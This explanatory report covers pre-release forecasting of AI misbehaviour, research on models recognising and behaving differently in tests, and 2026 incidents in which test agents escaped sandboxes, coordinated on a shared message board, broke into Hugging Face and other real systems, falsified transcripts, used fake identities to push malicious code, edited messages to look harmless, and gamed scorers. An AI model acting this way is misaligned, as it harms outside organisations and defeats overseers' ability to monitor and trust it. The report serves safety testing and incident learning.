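OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

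### Was the environment wrong, or the inputs?

A forecast based on old conversations can fail because the test environment differs from the live product, or because people write different things to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and on conversations from GPT-5.2, the model it replaced.

| Comparison | What differs | Error it measures |
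|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | The environment | Environment error |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The conversations | Input error |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | Both | Total error |

The two errors can partly cancel out. If the environment halves the apparent rate of a fault and the old conversations raise it by 50%, the forecast is 75% of the real rate, which makes both the environment and the conversations look more accurate than they are.

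The environment contributed most to the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which it has since fixed. Engineers can repair such a fault, but they can't collect next month's messages in advance.

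*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, so a score from multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to how safely the same model works as an agent.

Input error was smaller, but the models compared had similar features. A new tool or a sudden change in what users ask for could make old conversations much less useful. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates also varied more from week to week during a single model's time in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI changed the models' instructions during the period, which makes this comparison less clear. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones might have been better.

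### Imitating the tools of a coding agent

Chat replies are relatively easy to replay, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, network services and the results of earlier calls. Recreating these conditions exactly is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems is too dangerous.

OpenAI instead had GPT-5.4 play the tools. The trial used about 120,000 records of its own staff working with Codex, chosen from cases where the company still had the complete code. The simulator received four kinds of help:

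- the original run, so that it could give the same reply to the same command and reproduce temporary faults such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could execute commands that needed nothing from outside
- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and the replies they had received
- read-only access to network services

In the realism test, another GPT-5.4 call received the start of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of trials without the extra help and in 49.5% with all four kinds of help, where guessing would give 50%.

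This is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator were the same model and may share blind spots. The team also tuned both sets of instructions against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might still spot the difference. A convincing reply can also be wrong, as the experiments with simulated databases showed.

In a second check, more relevant to forecasting, GPT-5.4 repeated its own work with simulated tools, and its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real records. Williams and colleagues then used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. They do not report how GPT-5.5 behaved in real use, so their results do not show whether the forecast for coding agents was right.

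### What outsiders can repeat

Outside researchers cannot read ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people who had these conversations agreed to their publication in return for free access to older models. The team had three GPT-5 models write the final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given type of misbehaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is useful for noticing a large difference between two products but too low to settle a close comparison.

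Outsiders also cannot see the models' full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misleading conduct rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. A consumer group could therefore run a rough version of the test on several companies' chatbots. The method's accuracy for other companies' models is unknown, because the comparison with real use covered only OpenAI's. WildChat contains ordinary chats, so it offers little help with agents that handle payments.

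### How rare is too rare?

OpenAI says that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit is optimistic, because a fault with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of 200,000 replies. If it does not appear, testers can exclude only rates above about 1 in 67,000 with 95% confidence (the rule of three).

Finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has listed takes more examples. When the team searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations, it assumed that its audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times. This gave a threshold of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000 conversations, because a fault at that rate would occur 20 times on average and very probably at least ten times. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour.

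There is little evidence that the audit detects the misbehaviour it should. The team knows of only one significant new misbehaviour in these releases, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have caught it in a simulation before that release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is weak evidence of how well the audit would detect rare or well-hidden misbehaviour.

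How often a rare fault occurs depends on the size of the service. At a shop with 2,000 requests a day, a 1-in-200,000 fault would occur about once every 100 days. At a service with 100 million messages a day, it would occur 500 times a day. If the fault loses a customer's savings rather than producing a clumsy reply, even the shop needs red teams and fixed limits for such cases.

### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

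Another advantage of old conversations is that they look like real use, because they come from it. Models can often recognise artificial tests, which is called evaluation awareness. This matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass them all.

Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate call to the model classified each run as a test or real use. Two monitors read the model's reasoning. One looked for statements that the run was a test of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and the other looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or score the model.

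| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | None found |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The classifier mostly relied on plain clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

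The first row shows what the model can work out when someone gives it the whole record and asks. The other two rows show that evaluation comes up much less often in the model's reasoning during a task, when nobody asks about it. The averages also hide large differences between tests. The 26.8% comes mostly from one test about sabotaging safety work, where 43.7% of runs mentioned an evaluation. In eight of the 15 tests in that group, no runs did.

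The weakness of Challenging Prompts is that they are unrepresentative, because OpenAI selected them for difficulty. Like the simulation's prompts, they come from real users, so little in them marks them as tests. The comparison therefore does not show that the simulation forecasts better because it is more realistic.

A model may also show internal signs of recognising a test that don't appear in its reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for Anthropic to look for such signs. One copy of a model turns the model's internal numbers at a given moment into a short text, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from that text. Training rewards both copies for accurate recovery, so the text has to carry information about the model's internal state.

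Anthropic applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could attempt blackmail. In one run it declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the translated text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". On ten of 16 tests, the method found signs in more than 5% of runs that the model recognised it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing tests.

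These translations often contain false details, and a run counted as aware if any one of 50 sampled moments showed a sign that the model recognised the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model recognises one. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more natural, the signs became less frequent or stayed the same in every test, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

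Smaller models show a similar gap between internal signs that they recognise a test and what they write. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose inner workings anyone can inspect. In each, a simple calculation on the model's internal numbers separated test questions from real chats better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it recognised a test, and the calculation barely predicted which answers did contain one. Testers who count only open statements will therefore miss much of the internal evidence that a model can tell tests from real chats.

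### Does recognition change behaviour?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, and warns that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Recognising a test is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. Testers need a separate experiment to find out whether recognition changes a particular model's behaviour.

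Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not is a weak way to tell whether suspecting a test changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got better safety scores. But an obviously dangerous request may both look like a test and deserve a refusal, so suspecting a test might not have caused the refusals.

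Researchers can better judge whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by changing that recognition directly. In a technique called steering, they add a pattern to the model's internal numbers, or subtract one, while the model runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that when Anthropic's developers subtracted patterns linked to fake or suspicious content from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic report in which suppressing one such pattern led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Other patterns and random ones had much smaller effects, which makes it less likely that the steering had simply damaged the model.

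*Value Leakage* (2026) ran a simpler experiment that needs no access to the model's internals. It measured a bias in models' answers, then repeated the questions with an opening note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note reduced the bias in almost all of the models. Because only the note had changed, this is good evidence that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour. It does not show how often models conclude on their own that they are being tested.

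Other results suggest that many models do not change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition, and cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap is the difference in how readily a model obeys depending on whether the situation suggests that its developers are watching. Models have become much more capable since then, so the result may not hold for current ones.

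Recognising a test can make a model look either safer or less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if the situation seems to have no real consequences. The kind of test the model thinks it is taking also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its skill at following instructions than when it described a test of its limits. Testers therefore cannot correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score.

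A model can still behave differently in tests after mentions of testing are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add more notes about data types when a task looked like a test. They then replaced the parts of the reasoning that mentioned a test. One model still added the notes 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65 points more often. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to have this harmless habit, so the experiment shows only that such a difference can persist without any mention of a test.

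The experiments give good reason to distrust a test that finds no problems if the model can easily recognise it as a test, but they don't show how large the error is. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. Agents have also mistaken real systems for part of a test.

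### What a company with fewer conversations can do

The retailer has no archive of a million chats, but it can copy most of OpenAI's procedure. Before updating the refund assistant, it can write down how often it expects each fault, then repeat the count a month later with the same graders. It should also record a baseline forecast that assumes fault rates won't change. If forecasts based on its expensive tests are no more accurate than the baseline over several updates, the tests are adding little to its forecasts, though they may still find individual faults.

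The number of emails replayed limits the test to detecting fairly common faults. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of requests and an update would raise this to 1.5%. In 3,000 replayed emails, the old version would make about 30 of these mistakes and the new one about 45, but chance alone could produce a gap that large roughly one time in twelve. In a month's 30,000 emails, the figures would be about 300 and 450, and the difference would be clear. A fault that occurs in only 1.7 of every 100,000 emails would probably not appear even once in that month's mail.

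Replaying a version already in service is the most useful idea to borrow, because it tests the environment. The retailer runs the current assistant on last week's emails in the mock shop and compares the result with what happened in real use. If the assistant wrongly refused 300 customers in real use but only 150 in the mock shop, the mock shop reproduces only half of those mistakes. If the new version then makes 200 such mistakes there, the retailer should expect closer to 400 with real customers, provided that the mock shop distorts both versions' results equally.

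Before the assistant's first launch, the retailer has no conversations with an earlier version to replay. It can use customers' conversations with clerks instead, but people may write differently to a machine, so the first forecast will be rougher. The retailer can check that forecast against the first stage of the rollout and correct it before widening the release.

The retailer can also check whether the model can recognise its tests. It could mix 100 invented emails with 100 real ones, remove the customers' personal details and ask the model which are tests. If the model labels far more of the invented emails than the real ones as tests, its explanations may reveal the clues it used. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. An ordinary, believable complaint about a kettle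 may therefore work better than an elaborate story with forged letterheads.

To see whether the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test, the retailer can run the same emails with and without a note saying that this is a test. If the assistant checks customers' identity more often with the note, its ordinary test scores are probably too high. If nothing changes, either the assistant behaves the same way when it recognises a test, or it had already recognised the test without the note. Repeating the comparison with real emails in shadow mode, where there are fewer clues that it is being tested, would help show which explanation is right.

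## What happens when the test environment does not contain the tool?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against outsiders' computer systems. All three had been running capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, the testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment. Anthropic's agents worked in a contractor's environment with an internet connection that neither company knew about. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

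### OpenAI: out through a shared service

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection. They fetched software packages from Artifactory, a storage service inside OpenAI's research network. Many agents shared one login for Artifactory, which could fetch material from outside the network.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. Nobody had intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory, a storage service, but failed and left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

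By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, took administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. About a day later, agents were online again and had started a new message board.

From there the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They used login details that users had accidentally published, along with flaws in the platform's systems, to download four private collections of code. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

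OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | An alert about network probing led responders to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed the shared login from new work, then resumed testing |
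| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led to ExploitGym again | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and kept it off, the agents would probably not have broken into Hugging Face two weeks later. The responders found the message board that day, but in early July the incident response leaders still did not grasp its significance. OpenAI repaired the software flaw but let the same kind of agent, with the same tasks, look for another.

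The alert on 19 July went off because agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It was not about Hugging Face either. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

### What the independent reviewers found

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased research model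 that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

OpenAI describes the attack as agents looking for solutions online. The reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that most of the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because within hours they had found a way to produce the flag for any task. The agents had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not include.

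Some agents volunteered to fail their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent calling itself PHASEONE[big] handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because the research would help their peers.

Agents also experimented with falsifying their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the reviewers received. Either way, a tester who relies only on output from inside the sandbox is trusting a record the agent may be able to alter.

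OpenAI did not pay for the review, but it set the limits. The reviewers mainly examined the week of 7–13 July, so they did not cover the May incidents or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. They were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or repairs, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Their review is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

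### Anthropic and Irregular: a connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. All six runs used environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open.

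A later search found a fourth incident, from January. The table includes details that Anthropic added in September.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the invented target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
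| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public library of Python software; 15 real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them | Kept writing that everything was simulated |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

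Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 300 transcripts at random would have had only about a 1% chance of finding one of the six. The one-in-23,500 rate does not measure how safe Claude is online, because the total includes runs that may never have had a working connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything.

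Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* deals mainly with the company whose name matched the invented target. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name does not belong to anyone, but it missed the company's little-known web address. Irregular told the models where in the simulated network to find their target, but according to Anthropic, nothing in the prompts limited where they could look. When some of the models could not reach the simulated company, they found the real one. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar attack by an OpenAI model in Irregular's environment.

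Irregular also explains why nobody noticed the attacks on real systems. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Clients usually want thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, and ordinary security software flags nearly everything in the logs because attacking is the task.

### AISI: an open connection and a hard task

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

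In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

Agents also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts that earlier agents had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

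On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are far higher than the one in Anthropic's records, but AISI's agents all had a working connection and a very hard task. Some agents also built on what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The percentages therefore do not predict how often either model would go out of scope elsewhere.

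### What the incidents had in common

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through a shared service | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Problem with the task | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Some agents could not reach the simulated target | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
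| Limits in the prompt | Generic instructions, lighter than in OpenAI's products | No limits on where to look | Permitted and forbidden networks, but no rules for using the internet |
| Discovery | An alert, eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face | A search of old records, up to seven months later | An alert, within three days |

Tasks with no apparent solution are a factor in all three columns. OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

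That does not prove that the impossibility itself caused the cheating. An agent with an unsolvable task also works for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. AISI saw agents go out of scope even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

OpenAI's training had also rewarded such behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a website that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly, and this was scored as a success. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this sort of out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on.

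The agents at OpenAI were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all depended on the same storage service, Artifactory. A shared service can undo the separation between sandboxes even if each sandbox is secure. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment and now requires virtual machines for high-risk work, with two independent layers of network control.

Anthropic wrote in its prompt that there was no internet access, but Irregular's environment provided it, and neither company tested the connection before the runs. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners to meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its clients, and to recheck invented names before every run because people register new web addresses all the time.

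### Would the agents have stopped if they had known?

In July, Anthropic judged that its cybersecurity incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real companies for part of a game. It withdrew that judgement in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

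Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the original transcripts after changing the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw single pieces of the same evidence without the preceding context. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning towards the conclusion that it was allowed to continue.

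The reruns also weakened the most reassuring result from July. The internal research model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but in reruns from the same point it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-ups on the AISI incident. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines how the model's failure to act as intended contributed to the attack. The full study behind that post, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently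 attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent problems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went out of scope. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) describes the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

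The target in these replays is simulated, so a model that concludes this is correct, even if its reasons are bad. This limits what testers can infer from an attack. The model may have attacked because it did not care about the harm or because it did not believe anyone would be harmed. Its answers to direct questions are evidence against the second explanation but do not rule it out. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model writes that everything is simulated. That is sensible, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real people.

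In Anthropic's imitation of the incident with the malicious package, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

### How much would ordinary safeguards have helped?

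OpenAI argues that its customers do not face the same risk because its products run with more protection. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could reduce that rate to less than a hundredth of what it was with the lighter research set-up.

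A hundredfold reduction fits the argument that testers should judge the whole product, not only the model. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and writes that the rate "can" drop this far, so this may be the best result. The report gives no starting rate or number of runs, and it names ChatGPT's set-up in one place and Codex's in another. The comparison also changed the instructions and the software together, so it does not show which of them mattered.

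The remaining risk depends on scale. Suppose 10% of runs overstep in the research set-up and 0.1% in the product. About 20 of every 20,000 product runs would then overstep. If the agents share a message board, a single agent can also pass its discovery to hundreds of others.

Laboratories can keep the instructions about scope during a test, but they have to leave the filter off, because a filter that blocks hacking would also block the test. The instructions might lower the measured capability a little. If OpenAI's result holds up, keeping them would be a precaution with little downside.

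Anthropic checked which of its protections would have caught its three main incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action, catch this kind of behaviour reliably. The filters on Claude Fable 5, the publicly available model, would have blocked all three incidents, and the automatic reviewer in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

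OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because those agents discussed their cheating openly, but OpenAI improved its detection after learning what to look for. The more useful change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

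The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, which the two can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. These terms are much broader than those of the review at OpenAI. AISI has said it also intends to commission a METR review.

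### What an ordinary company can learn

Much of this does not apply to a retailer testing a refund assistant. The laboratories told their agents to break into computers, removed the filters against hacking and let some agents work for more than a day. OpenAI also used an unreleased model trained for persistence and ran tens of thousands of agents. The refund assistant has five tools and no command line, and it has no reason to attack anything when told to answer customers. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to misbehave this way in ordinary use, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

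However, the separation is not complete. OpenAI's trouble began with a spreadsheet and a missing file, which are common in any office. The retailer should therefore include tasks that the assistant cannot complete. In one test, the payment service could stay offline all day while a customer demands an immediate refund. The assistant should tell the customer about the delay and pass the case to a clerk. Testers would check whether it tries to issue the refund another way, such as with the fake payment key in an old order comment. The assistant also needs a clear way to give up, which the early version of Opus 4.6 lacked.

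If two runs use the mock shop's order database at the same time, one assistant may read a comment that the other left on an order and treat it as an instruction. Resetting the shop before each run does not prevent this, so simultaneous runs need separate copies of the orders, mail and payments.

Invented details can belong to real people. An email address that a tester makes up at a popular provider may already have an owner, who would receive the assistant's emails if the mail tool were connected by mistake. The retailer can use domains reserved for examples, such as example.com, and check its invented company names and phone numbers before each round of tests.

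If a consultant builds the mock shop, the two companies should write down who blocks the outside connections, who checks from inside the shop before each round that the block works, who watches the runs and who can stop them. Telling the model that it has no internet access does not replace that check. Anthropic told Claude this in a prompt when it was false, which gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation.

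The retailer should also state the limits of the task clearly. "Issue refunds only through the payment tool, and pass the case to a clerk if it fails" leaves less room for invention than "resolve the customer's problem". Clues about authorisation made a large difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour, whereas Mythos 5 produced justifications for continuing. Instructions are useful, but the payment system still has to enforce the $100 limit.

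A live monitor, like a grader, should judge the assistant's actions before it reads any explanation. That way, it blocks an email that would send a customer's details to an unknown address, even if the assistant calls the address a test account. Whoever receives the alert should have the authority to stop every run at once, without first proving that something serious has happened.

An ordinary company may also be affected by someone else's test. Anthropic's models got into real organisations through weak passwords and services that required no login. AISI advises businesses to secure their passwords and logins and to be careful with code from strangers. In AISI's own incident, the last barrier between the malicious code and the public was a volunteer who read the submission and rejected it.

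## What do organisations do in practice, and which failures have passed their tests?

The organisations whose agents attacked outsiders in the summer of 2026 had security staff, outside partners and enough computing power for thousands of runs. Many companies that build agents have only a few developers who test between other tasks, and someone who reads the output. Few publish how they test, so the evidence on their testing comes mainly from surveys, interviews and open-source projects, whose test code anyone can read.

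### People check most of the output

The most detailed account is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users, and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Only 86 of the responses concerned an agent in production or a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so the main results come from even fewer people:

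| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How do you check the agent's work? (several answers allowed) | 31 survey respondents | 74% use people, 52% another model, 42% fixed rules |
| How many steps does it take before a person intervenes? | 60 survey respondents | At most 10 for 68% of agents, fewer than 5 for 47% |
| Who are its main users? | 67 survey respondents | The company's own employees for 52%, outside customers for 40% |
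| Do you have a set of test cases with expected answers? | 20 interviewed teams | 15 had none |

The 74% therefore represents 23 of 31 people. Even a random sample of that size would leave a range of about 57% to 86%, and this sample was not random. The researchers advertised the survey at two industry events, in an online course and on social media, and began the interviews with teams in their own professional network. Most of those teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have become much more capable since 2025, so the limits on steps may have loosened.

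"Human checking" covers two activities. In some teams, experts help write test cases and judge the agent's answers during development. In others, staff approve each of the agent's proposals in live use, as when an engineer carries out a repair the agent recommended. This second practice is supervised use, and a team that relies on it may have tested very little before rollout.

The 15 teams without a test set relied on customer feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which two groups of users receive different versions. This leaves users to discover some of the faults. The teams' reasons were understandable. Regulated fields have little public data, and collecting and labelling cases can take months. Some suppliers adapt the agent so much for each client that a test set built for one would not suit the next. Errors can also take a long time to show. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals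 may learn of a mistake only when a patient's treatment is delayed or the company loses money.

Four of the five teams that built a test set made it from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. The retailer could do the same with its archive of refund requests.

Many teams limit the harm an agent can do instead of trying to prove that it makes no mistakes. One agent can read a live system but only writes bug reports for engineers. Others can change code, but only in a sandbox, where fixed checks run before anything goes live. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a workflow that people laid out in advance.

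The interviewed teams put quality ahead of security, and many expected design choices such as read-only access to keep their agents secure. Read-only access stops an agent from deleting an order, but an agent that can read orders and answer emails can still send someone's phone number to a stranger. In the survey, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

### Few companies know whether an update is an improvement

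In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed companies linked to a startup accelerator around the turn of 2026. Of the 50 companies invited, 27 answered. Seventeen (63%) reported low confidence after an update that the new version was better, and two reported no confidence.

Seven of the 27 companies (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for judging their product, so they could not have run an acceptance test. Another nine relied on a handful of good examples and inspected the results by hand, and only three had structured test data with automatic scoring. Developers did the testing as a side task at 19 companies, and three companies left testing entirely to users after release.

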